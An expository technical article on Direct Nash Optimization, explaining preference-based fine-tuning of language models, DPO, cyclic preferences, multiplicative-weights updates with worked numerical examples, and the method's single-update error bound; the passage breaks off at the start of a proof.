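# Direct Nash Optimization: training a language model on its own graded answers toward a Nash policy

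## Background: learning from pairwise preferences without a score

Microsoft Research introduced Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), a method for fine-tuning large language models, in 2024. The model being trained writes several answers to each prompt, a stronger model such as GPT-4 grades them, and a training step makes the better answers more likely relative to the worse ones. The updated model then writes new answers, and the process repeats. DNO takes its name from the Nash equilibrium in game theory. It treats training as a contest between ways of answering, and its goal is an equilibrium in this contest, a way of answering that no rival beats more than half the time.

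### Comparisons, and the scores behind them

A language model that has only been pre-trained continues text and does not reliably answer the way a user would like. To correct this, developers collect comparisons, each with a prompt, two responses and a label that marks the better response. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The rejected one tells the student to say they were busy, and that professors have to deal with it. The mathematics is the same whether the labels come from people or from another language model.

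Comparisons are easy to collect but awkward to optimize, so the usual first step turns them into scores. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests from 1952, gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number $r(x,y)$ and assumes that the chance of preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference:

$$\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

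If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Developers fit a "reward model", usually another neural network, to produce the scores that make the labels they collected most probable.

### From the reward model to the DPO loss

A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response, and in this role it goes by the name of a policy. The standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes the fitted scores and looks for the policy that maximizes

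$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. Without the penalty, optimization tends to produce strange responses that the reward model overrates.

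This pipeline trains two models, the second by reinforcement learning, which is often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues dropped the separate reward model in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO. Their starting point is that the penalized objective has an exact solution for any scores:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

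$Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. But the equation can be turned round to give the score in terms of the policy, $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. In that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that fits the policy directly to the labels, with $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one:

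$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Minimizing the DPO loss widens the gap between the two log-ratios, with the strongest effect on pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. Because the loss depends only on this gap, the preferred response can even lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses more. In practice DPO runs much like ordinary supervised training, which is much of its appeal, and the version of DNO that Microsoft ran uses this loss almost unchanged.

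DPO still assumes Bradley-Terry, however. The score has moved inside the policy, but each response still has exactly one.

### Preferences that no score can reproduce

Suppose three equal groups of raters compare responses $a$, $b$ and $c$. One group ranks them $a, b, c$ from best to worst, another $b, c, a$, and the last $c, a, b$. Two thirds of the raters then prefer $a$ to $b$, two thirds prefer $b$ to $c$, and two thirds prefer $c$ to $a$. No scoring function $r$ can match all three majorities, because it would need $r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a)$.

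No Bradley-Terry scores, however precise, can reproduce these preferences. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of $a$ over $b$ equal $r(a) - r(b)$, so the log-odds around any closed loop must sum to zero. In this three-response cycle, each is $\log 2$, and they sum to about 2.08. If every pair appears equally often in the data, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either response winning each comparison, although every comparison has a two-to-one majority.

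Each of these raters is consistent; the cycle appears only when their votes are pooled. (Psychologists have long disputed whether individuals have cyclic preferences, but the argument does not require that they do.) *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under a random model of preferences, the probability of at least one cycle among $n$ responses approaches one exponentially fast as $n$ grows. The constant in the exponent is small, however, so the bound gives little reason to expect a cycle among the half-dozen responses that a training run might compare for one prompt.

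When responses are nearly tied, a small change in the mix of raters can completely change which response a score-maximizing policy gives. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) analyses a population of three rater types whose pooled preferences also form a cycle. If one type is slightly rarer than the other two, one response scores slightly higher, and the policy gives that response every time. If that type is instead slightly more common than the others, the policy always gives a different response.

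### A game between two policies

The alternative is to work with the comparisons themselves. A preference function $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)$ gives the probability that a rater prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ for a prompt $x$. Munos and colleagues interpret this as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$. The only requirement is that the probabilities for the two directions sum to one, so if $y$ wins against $y'$ 70% of the time, $y'$ wins the other 30%. Preferences can therefore form cycles, where raters usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

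The definition extends from responses to policies. Draw a prompt, draw one response from each policy, and average:

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x),\; y' \sim \pi'(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

This is a game in which two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the rate at which their policy beats the other's. The payoffs add up to one, so one player gains what the other loses. A Nash policy $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against every policy $\pi$, that is, $\mathcal{P}(\pi^* \succ \pi) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$. Voting theorists call it the minimax winner.

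Such a policy always exists, even when every individual response loses to some other response. Let $v$ be the highest win rate that a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Both players choose from the same policies under the same rules, so both can guarantee $v$. Von Neumann's minimax theorem (1928) shows that the two guaranteed win rates in such a game add up to 1, so $v = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Any policy that guarantees this win rate is a Nash policy. The theorem assumes that players can mix their options freely, which a neural network of fixed size can do only approximately.

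In the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, a policy that always answers $a$ loses to $c$ two times in three. A policy that picks each response a third of the time wins against $a$ with probability $\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}$, and likewise against $b$ and $c$. So the uniform mixture is the Nash policy, and no policy that always gives the same answer can be one.

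The Nash policy also behaves better near ties. In the population that Munos and colleagues describe, suppose the rare type makes up 31.3% of raters and the other two 34.3% each. The Nash policy then gives the three responses with probabilities 34.3%, 34.3% and 31.3%, and these probabilities change smoothly as the population changes. Nothing is lost when the preferences do come from a score, because the policy with the highest score is then also a Nash policy. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) makes this point and proves that RLHF and DPO can miss the Nash policy altogether. In its counterexample, the Nash policy chooses two of three options equally often and the third less often, but still with nonzero probability. Reward-based training from a uniform start can reach only a single winner, an even split between two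 options, or an even split among all three.

The preference function is the only standard for judging answers in this game, so if the raters reward confident nonsense, the Nash policy will produce it.

### Where the training responses come from

Methods of this family also differ in whose responses they train on, and when. Offline training, as in the original form of DPO, uses a dataset fixed in advance. The policy changes as it learns, so the comparisons eventually concern responses that the model would no longer write. Purely on-policy training samples responses from the latest policy, updates on them at once, discards them and samples again. This keeps the data fresh but requires generating text throughout training.

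Batched on-policy training falls between offline and fully online training. The developer samples a batch about the size of a whole dataset from the current policy, trains on it for one or more passes, and then samples again. The training data can also include other material, such as responses by a stronger model. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses this scheme, and notes in a footnote that the name abuses the terminology because the procedure is neither fully online nor strictly on-policy. Batching seems to lose little performance. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), who found that a model that refreshed its responses only every few updates did about as well as with fully online training, and much better than with offline methods.

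### SPO and Nash-MD

DNO grew out of two earlier methods for finding a Nash policy. The standard approach is to train two policies against each other, which is known to be unstable and requires holding two large models in memory. Swamy and colleagues showed that one policy is enough, because two players who start from the same policy and follow the same deterministic rule in a symmetric game remain identical. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), samples several responses from the current policy, has a rater compare them, and uses each response's share of wins as its reward. The update then multiplies the response's probability by an exponential of that reward. The average of all the policies produced during training converges to a Nash policy, but the last policy may not.

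Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated robots and small games. On a three-option game with cyclic preferences, SPO found the Nash policy almost exactly, while a reward model trained on the same kind of feedback drove the policy to a single option. They left language models to future work, noting the obstacle that each prompt would need several samples of its own because responses are comparable only within a prompt. With the robots, they could score each new attempt against a stored queue of earlier ones.

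Nash-MD, by Munos and colleagues, trains the policy against a different opponent, a blend of the policy itself and the model from which training began. The game also includes a KL penalty for straying from that starting model. With these changes, the last policy itself converges, so the earlier ones don't need to be stored. Munos and colleagues tested the method on text summarization and said the experiment was meant to show that it could run, not that it beat RLHF.

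Neither method spread to large training runs, which Rosset and colleagues attribute to purely on-policy learning. The reward is a win rate against the current policy, so it changes whenever the policy does. The training program must update the policy, the reward and a baseline (an estimate it subtracts to reduce noise) together but at different speeds, which makes tuning delicate and runs unstable.

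### How AlpacaEval 2.0 measures the result

Most of the published evidence on DNO comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0. It has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what users typed into a public demonstration of an early chatbot. The tested model answers each instruction, and GPT-4 Turbo judges that answer against a stored one from a fixed opponent, also GPT-4 Turbo. The judge returns a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average over all instructions is the raw win rate. The opponent scores exactly 50% against itself. In the notation above, the raw win rate estimates $\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$ for a single $\pi'$, whereas a Nash policy has to win at least half the time against every $\pi'$.

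Longer answers can easily inflate the raw win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared the opponent model with its own standard answers. It won 22.9% of the time when prompted to be concise and 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible. They therefore fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from which model wrote the answer, how hard the instruction is for the opponent, and the difference in length. Setting the length difference to zero and averaging the predictions gives the length-controlled (LC) win rate, an estimate of how the model would have done with answers as long as the opponent's. With the same two prompts, the LC win rate varies only between 41.9% and 51.6%.

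Correcting for length can reorder the leaderboard. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4%, while a Mistral-based model that wrote answers nearly twice as long fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with only 38 models to compare, the evidence for that improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07). The correction does not address the other weaknesses of model judges. Scores are also comparable only when the judge and opponent are the same. Tsai and colleagues changed both when they re-implemented DNO, and they warn against comparing their scores with those on the public leaderboard.

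### What DNO set out to do

Corby Rosset and five colleagues at Microsoft Research published DNO in April 2024. It was meant to combine the advantages of DPO, which was stable and needed little compute but relied on scores, with those of SPO and Nash-MD, which didn't need scores but were hard to run at scale. DNO takes its reward from SPO. In *Direct Nash Optimization*, a Microsoft Research Forum talk, Rosset describes this reward as the expected win rate against the model's own behaviour, or "basically competing against yourself". DNO replaces the reinforcement learning step with DPO's contrastive loss. Batched sampling keeps the reward fixed while the model trains on each batch, and allows the candidates to include answers from a stronger model.

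The paper contains two algorithms. Ideal DNO assumes exact win rates, and the proofs are about this version. The practical version, DNO-Prct, estimates win rates from a handful of graded answers and keeps only pairs with a clear difference in grade. It produced the benchmark results.

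## The ideal update, worked on three responses that beat each other in a cycle

Ideal DNO assumes that the exact preference probability is available for any two responses and that the policy can be any probability distribution. No real training run meets either assumption, but both are easy to satisfy with one prompt and three possible responses, and the whole update is then short enough to write out. The game below is invented, and its figures are calculated directly, not taken from a published experiment.

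The three responses are A, B and C. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.9. The current policy $\pi_t$ produces A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. By symmetry, the Nash policy produces each response a third of the time.

### The reward is a win rate against the current policy

DNO's reward, the expected win rate against the current policy, is a weighted sum over the answers $y'$ that this policy might give:

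$$r_t(x,y) = \sum_{y'} \pi_t(y' \mid x)\, \mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x).$$

In the example there is only one prompt, so $x$ drops out. A response ties with itself, which counts as half a win:

$$\begin{aligned} r_t(A) &= 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.54,\\ r_t(B) &= 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.38,\\ r_t(C) &= 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.58. \end{aligned}$$

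B wins nine of ten direct comparisons with C, but C has the higher reward because the current policy mostly answers A, which usually beats B and usually loses to C. A response's reward therefore depends on which responses the policy currently gives.

The rewards also rank C first, then A, then B, with no cycle. Within one update, DNO therefore works with a single score per response, as RLHF does. The cycle has its effect across updates, because the rewards change when the policy changes. After the update worked out below, A's reward drops from 0.54 to 0.50 and C's rises from 0.58 to 0.62.

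The average of $r_t$ over the policy's own responses is always one half, because it is the policy's win rate against itself. Several arguments below depend on this.

### The target of one update

Given these rewards, the next policy should win as often as possible against $\pi_t$ without moving too far from it. That is, it should maximize

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_t(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

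The first term is the average of $r_t$ over responses from $\pi$. So this is the RLHF objective again, with $r_t$ in place of the fitted score, the current policy in place of the fixed reference, and $\eta$ in place of $\beta$. It has the same kind of exact solution:

$$\pi_{t+1}^{\star}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_t(x)}\, \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{r_t(x,y)/\eta}, \qquad Z_t(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{r_t(x,y)/\eta}.$$

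Rosset and colleagues call this the soft policy iteration target. Game theorists call the same rule Hedge, or the multiplicative weights update. Rosset and colleagues call $\eta$ the learning rate, but DNO divides the reward by $\eta$, so a larger value makes the step smaller. Swamy and colleagues multiply the reward by $\eta$ instead, so in their paper a larger value makes the step larger.

With $\eta = 0.5$, the update multiplies the three probabilities by $e^{1.08}$, $e^{0.76}$ and $e^{1.16}$:

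| Response | $\pi_t$ | $r_t$ | $e^{r_t/\eta}$ | Product | $\pi_{t+1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.54 | 2.945 | 1.472 | 0.535 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.38 | 2.138 | 0.641 | 0.233 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.58 | 3.190 | 0.638 | 0.232 |

Dividing each product by their sum, $Z_t = 2.752$, gives the last column. B's probability falls by about a fifth, and A and C gain similar amounts. In relative terms, C's probability rises by 16% and A's by 7%.

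Because a win rate lies between 0 and 1, one exact update can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most $e^{1/\eta}$, which is about 7.4 here. The update only rescales existing probabilities, so a response that the current policy would almost never write stays rare after one step, however good it is.

### Fitting the target with pairs

As with DPO, nobody can compute the normalizer $Z_t(x)$ for a language model, and DNO gets around this with the same rearrangement. Any policy $\pi$ is the exact target for some reward function, namely

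$$r_{\pi,t}(x,y) = \eta \log \frac{Z_t(x)\, \pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}.$$

Rosset and colleagues call this the policy's internal reward. (They write the normalizer as a separate term, $\eta Z_t(x)$, and omit its logarithm. Tsai and colleagues restore the logarithm in their restatement, and the omission doesn't affect what follows.) If the internal reward equals the win rate $r_t$ for every response, then $\pi$ is the target policy. So we can treat training as a regression, adjusting $\pi$ until its internal reward matches $r_t$.

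The normalizer is still in the formula, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt. Take two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, subtract the second internal reward from the first, and it cancels:

$$\Delta_{\pi,t} = \eta \left( \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_t(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2 \mid x)} \right).$$

Everything on the right is available from the two models. SPPO, a related method by Wu and colleagues, works with single responses and treats the normalizer as a constant. *COMAL* (2024), a paper on another algorithm for the same game, points out that the normalizer may not be constant, so SPPO's update is not exactly the multiplicative one.

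The quantity to match is the difference in win rates, $\Delta_t^{\star} = r_t(x,y_1) - r_t(x,y_2)$. DNO passes both differences through the logistic function, which gives a target $p = \sigma(\Delta_t^{\star})$ and a prediction $q = \sigma(\Delta_{\pi,t})$, and compares the two with the cross-entropy loss:

$$\ell = -\,p \log q - (1-p) \log(1-q).$$

For a given pair, the loss is lowest when $\Delta_{\pi,t} = \Delta_t^{\star}$. Setting the target $\sigma(\Delta_t^{\star})$ to one gives the DPO loss, which the practical version of DNO uses.

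For the pair C and B, the difference in win rates is $0.58 - 0.38 = 0.20$, so the target is $\sigma(0.20) = 0.55$. This is not the probability that C beats B, which is 0.1. The fitted policy has $\eta$ times the gap between the two log-ratios equal to 0.20, so with $\eta = 0.5$ the gap itself is 0.40. The pair A and B has a win-rate difference of 0.16 and a log-ratio gap of 0.32. These two pairs are enough to recover the whole target policy without ever computing $Z_t$:

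$$\frac{\pi_{t+1}(C)}{\pi_{t+1}(B)} = \frac{0.2}{0.3}\, e^{0.40} = 0.995, \qquad \frac{\pi_{t+1}(A)}{\pi_{t+1}(B)} = \frac{0.5}{0.3}\, e^{0.32} = 2.295.$$

Since the three probabilities must sum to one, B gets $1/(1 + 0.995 + 2.295) = 0.233$, as before.

The signal in each pair is weak. Before training, the two log-ratios are equal, so the predicted preference is 0.5 and the loss on the pair C and B is 0.693. At the optimum, the loss is 0.688. Noise could easily hide a difference that small if the win rates were estimated from a few comparisons.

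Ideal DNO, Algorithm 1 in the paper, is then short:

1. Start from a policy $\pi_1$ that is uniform over all responses.
2. In iteration $t$, compute $r_t(x,y)$ for all prompts and responses.
3. Draw prompts and pairs of responses, and let $\pi_{t+1}$ be the policy with the lowest average loss on them.
4. After $T$ iterations, return the uniform mixture of $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$.

### Why the pairs can come from any source

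Step 3 does not require the responses in the pairs to come from a particular policy. The usual alternative is PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, which aims at the same target by directly maximizing the win rate minus the KL penalty. It estimates both from responses sampled from $\pi$, the policy being trained, so after every gradient step the old samples come from a slightly wrong distribution. PPO can correct for this while the policy stays close to the one that generated the samples, but it soon needs new ones. Rosset and colleagues add that leaving out $Z_t$, which does not affect the optimum, can make the gradient estimates very noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, which also has to be estimated from fresh samples.

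Under DNO's loss, each pair of responses has its own correct log-ratio gap. For the pair C and B, the correct gap is 0.40 whether the pair makes up half of the training data or a hundredth of it, and whether the responses came from the current policy, an older one or GPT-4. DNO can therefore include a stronger model's answers in its training data.

This freedom has limits. The pairs must link all the responses that matter. If the only pair were A and B, the loss would fix the ratio between those two and leave C undetermined. A real network cannot match every pair exactly, so the choice of pairs affects which errors remain (the error bound for a single update makes this precise). The opponents in the definition of $r_t$ must still come from $\pi_t$. If a developer also takes the training responses from $\pi_t$, the same samples can serve both purposes, which is one reason Rosset and colleagues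 give for doing so.

### Each policy beats the one before it

The target policy has a guaranteed advantage over the policy it replaces, and the proof takes two lines. If the policy stays at $\pi_t$, the objective equals one half, because the policy ties with itself and the KL penalty is zero. The target maximizes the objective, so its value cannot be lower:

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi_{t+1}^{\star} \succ \pi_t) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{t+1}^{\star}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_t(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

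Rosset and colleagues call this monotonic improvement. In the example, the new policy's win rate against the old one is

$$0.535 \times 0.54 + 0.233 \times 0.38 + 0.232 \times 0.58 = 0.512.$$

The KL divergence is 0.0117, so the bound gives $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.0117 = 0.506$. Substituting the formula for the target shows that the actual gain is exactly $\eta$ times the sum of two KL divergences, from the new policy to the old and from the old to the new. The bound includes only one of them, and the two are nearly equal for small steps, so the actual gain is about twice the guaranteed one.

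This guarantee holds for a trained network only to the extent that the network approximates the exact target. Even then, as Tsai and colleagues note, the guarantee concerns the previous policy and the preference function used in training. It does not imply that a benchmark score will rise with each iteration or that the student will outperform a fixed teacher.

### Moving away from equilibrium

In this game, the update moves the policy away from the uniform Nash policy, which no policy can beat, even though the updated policy wins 51.2% of the time against its predecessor. The KL divergence from the Nash policy to $\pi_t$ rises from 0.0702 before the update to 0.0825 after it.

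To see why, take the logarithm of the update and average it over the Nash policy $\pi^*$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \| \pi_{t+1}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \| \pi_t) = \log Z_t - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathcal{P}(\pi^* \succ \pi_t) = \log Z_t - \frac{0.5}{\eta}.$$

The last step holds because the uniform policy in this game ties with every policy. $Z_t$ is the average of $e^{r_t/\eta}$ over the current policy. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents, which is $0.5/\eta$ here, so the distance can never shrink. In the example, $\log Z_t = 1.0123$ and $0.5/\eta = 1$, and the difference is the increase of 0.0123.

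The same argument works with values other than 0.9 and with other numbers of responses, as long as there is a Nash policy that gives every response some probability. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that the strategies in such games move away from equilibrium and toward the boundary, where some options have almost no probability. Their result also covers players with different step sizes and step sizes that decrease over time.

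Cheung, in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (2018), independently reached a similar result and explained the drift. If the policy changed continuously, it would circle the equilibrium at a constant KL distance. Each discrete step overshoots the circle a little, and the overshoots add up. A larger $\eta$ makes them smaller but doesn't remove them. Doubling $\eta$ in the example would cut the drift per step to about a quarter, but each step would cover only half the distance.

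Repeating the exact update ten times gives the following policies. The "best reply" column shows how often the current policy's strongest opponent beats it, which would be 50% for a Nash policy.

| Policy | A | B | C | Win rate against the previous policy | Win rate against policy 1 | Best reply's win rate | KL from Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | – | 50.0% | 58.0% | 0.0702 |
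| 2 | 0.535 | 0.233 | 0.232 | 51.2% | 51.2% | 62.1% | 0.0825 |
| 5 | 0.386 | 0.133 | 0.481 | 52.2% | 53.8% | 60.1% | 0.1355 |
| 8 | 0.133 | 0.238 | 0.629 | 52.3% | 52.7% | 69.8% | 0.2065 |
| 11 | 0.076 | 0.617 | 0.307 | 54.2% | 45.4% | 62.4% | 0.3167 |
| Mixture of 1–11 | 0.299 | 0.271 | 0.430 | – | 51.4% | 55.2% | 0.0203 |

The favourite response changes from A to C and then to B, and each new favourite beats the previous one. Each policy also beats the one before it, by a growing margin, but policy 11 loses to policy 1. This can happen because "beats" is not transitive between policies, just as it is not transitive between responses.

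Less exact methods cycle in the same way. *COMAL* describes this for DPO repeated on fresh samples in a three-response game with a cycle. The policy repeatedly becomes nearly certain of one response, then switches to a different one that the new data favour.

Sampling noise can make the drift worse. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, studied players who update on the opponent's sampled move instead of their full strategy. With a fixed learning rate, the players eventually spend almost all their time on nearly deterministic strategies, even where the equilibrium is a mixture. This result describes the very long run, however, and a language model trained for a few iterations may never get near it.

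The updates work much better without a cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 90% of the time, and B and C tie. Then A's reward is always 0.4 above the others, each update multiplies its odds by $e^{0.8}$, and after five updates the policy correctly answers A 98% of the time. In general, if preferences come from a score, the expected win rate ranks responses in the order of their scores under any policy. Every update then moves probability toward better responses, and each policy is at least as good as all the earlier ones. The drift is a problem only when preferences don't come from a score, which is the case that motivated the game.

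### What converges is the average

In the last row of the table, the mixture of all eleven policies does far better than most of its members. No opponent beats it more than 55.2% of the time, while policy 11 alone can be beaten 62.4% of the time. The policies err in different directions around the cycle, so their errors partly cancel in the mixture.

Swamy and colleagues prove that this works in general, using an argument from online learning. Regret measures how much better the best fixed response would have done than the policies a player used. An algorithm has no regret if its average regret per round goes to zero, whatever the opponent does. In self-play, the policy's own win rate is one half in every round. A fixed response $y$ would have won $r_t(y)$ of the time in round $t$, and the average of $r_t(y)$ over all rounds is its win rate against the mixture $\bar\pi$ of all the policies.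 Average regret is therefore the best reply's win rate against $\bar\pi$ minus one half, and a no-regret algorithm drives this difference to zero. Their result covers any no-regret algorithm, including the multiplicative update.

For this update, the proof of no regret is also short. Take logarithms and add up all $T$ steps:

$$\log \pi_{T+1}(y) - \log \pi_1(y) = \frac{1}{\eta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(y) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log Z_t.$$

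The first term on the left is at most zero, because no probability exceeds one. As for the normalizers, a standard inequality for bounded quantities (Hoeffding's lemma) gives $\log Z_t \le \frac{1}{2\eta} + \frac{1}{8\eta^2}$. Rearranging,

$$\mathcal{P}(y \succ \bar\pi) \;=\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta}{T} \log \frac{1}{\pi_1(y)} + \frac{1}{8\eta}.$$

If a response kept winning, its probability would have to keep growing, and it can't grow past one.

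A large $\eta$ makes the last error term small but slows the updates, so the middle term needs more iterations to shrink. If $\eta$ grows with the square root of the planned number of iterations, the total error falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, the same rate Swamy and colleagues give for SPO. They prove a faster rate, close to $1/T$, when a single option beats all others by a clear margin.

The claim that the average converges therefore depends on a condition on the step size. If $\eta$ stays fixed, the term $1/(8\eta)$ never vanishes, and Cheung notes that the standard analysis then leaves it unclear whether the average reaches equilibrium. With $\eta = 0.5$ this term alone is 0.25, so the bound is too loose to tell us much about the example, where the mixture was only 5.2 points from equilibrium. There is some reason for optimism about fixed steps, because *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in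 Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, 2025) proved that average regret vanishes for a different rule, gradient descent with a constant step, in a family of games that generalize rock-paper-scissors.

### Why nobody deploys the mixture

To answer a prompt with $\bar\pi$, we pick one of the $T$ policies at random and use it to generate the entire response, so all $T$ models must be stored and ready to run. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, call the required storage and computation "enormous", and Munos and colleagues want an algorithm whose last policy converges for the same reason. Rosset and colleagues concede that deploying the mixture is unrealistic.

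Swamy and colleagues avoid the difficulty in theory by assuming a convex set of policies, in which any mixture of policies is itself a single policy in the set. This assumption fails for neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average the probabilities they assign to responses.

The published DNO runs had three or six iterations. A mixture of that many models would be inconvenient but possible to run, and it would bring little of the theoretical benefit. The bound depends on $\log(1/\pi_1(y))$, which is large for any long text. If the starting model gives a 300-token response an average probability of one half per token, the logarithm is about 208. Even with the best choice of $\eta$, it then takes about 42,000 iterations to guarantee that this response beats the mixture at most 55% of the time. Storing that many copies of a 7-billion-parameter model would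 take almost 600 terabytes. This is a worst-case figure, and actual convergence may be much faster. Still, in a uniform mixture over three iterations, a third of all answers would come from the starting model.

The averaging takes little computation when a policy is a short list of numbers. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) draw a set of responses to one prompt from a fixed model, then run a variant of the exponential update on the probabilities of those responses. The average over all rounds is a list of the same length, so they can return it directly.

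For DNO, Rosset and colleagues rely on monotonic improvement and keep the policy that does best on held-out prompts. The practical version of SPO chooses its final policy the same way. This is sensible if the preferences contain no strong cycles, since later policies are then better in every respect that the preference function measures. With cycles, the policy that does best in validation is the best one against the opponent used there, and another opponent may beat it easily. Guaranteeing that the last policy itself converges requires changing the update, for instance by anchoring it to a fixed reference model.

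## The error bound for a single update

The results so far assume that training reaches each target policy exactly. In practice, training picks the policy that best fits a finite set of pairs, and this policy misses the target by some amount. Rosset and colleagues bound the miss for a single update in their Theorem 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random draw of the training pairs,

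$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi_{t+1}(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi_{t+1}^{\star}(\cdot \mid x)\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{C_t\, R_{\max}^2\, \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}\right).$$

Here $\pi_{t+1}$ is the learned policy and $\pi_{t+1}^{\star}$ is the soft policy iteration target. The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each response. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies with no response in common. If two policies are 0.05 apart, their win rates against any opponent differ by at most five percentage points.

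The right-hand side has these parts:

- $N$ is the number of training pairs. Because the distance on the left is squared, halving it takes four times as many pairs.
- $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from. It enters only through its logarithm.
- $R_{\max}$ limits how far any of these policies can move from $\pi_t$.
- $C_t$, the concentrability coefficient, measures how well the training pairs cover the responses that matter.
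- $O(\cdot)$ hides a constant factor.

### Realizability and boundedness

The theorem requires two assumptions. The first, realizability, is that the class $\Pi$ contains the exact target. Since the policy at iteration $t$ isn't known in advance, $\Pi$ must contain the exact update of every policy that training might produce. If the target were outside $\Pi$, some error would remain no matter how many pairs the developer collected.

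Boundedness means that $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}$ lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ for every policy in the class, every prompt and every response. Rosset and colleagues admit that an explicit bound on log probabilities is unconventional, but argue that developers can measure this ratio directly and control it.

### From the training loss to the distance between policies

The proof tracks the learned policy's log-error,

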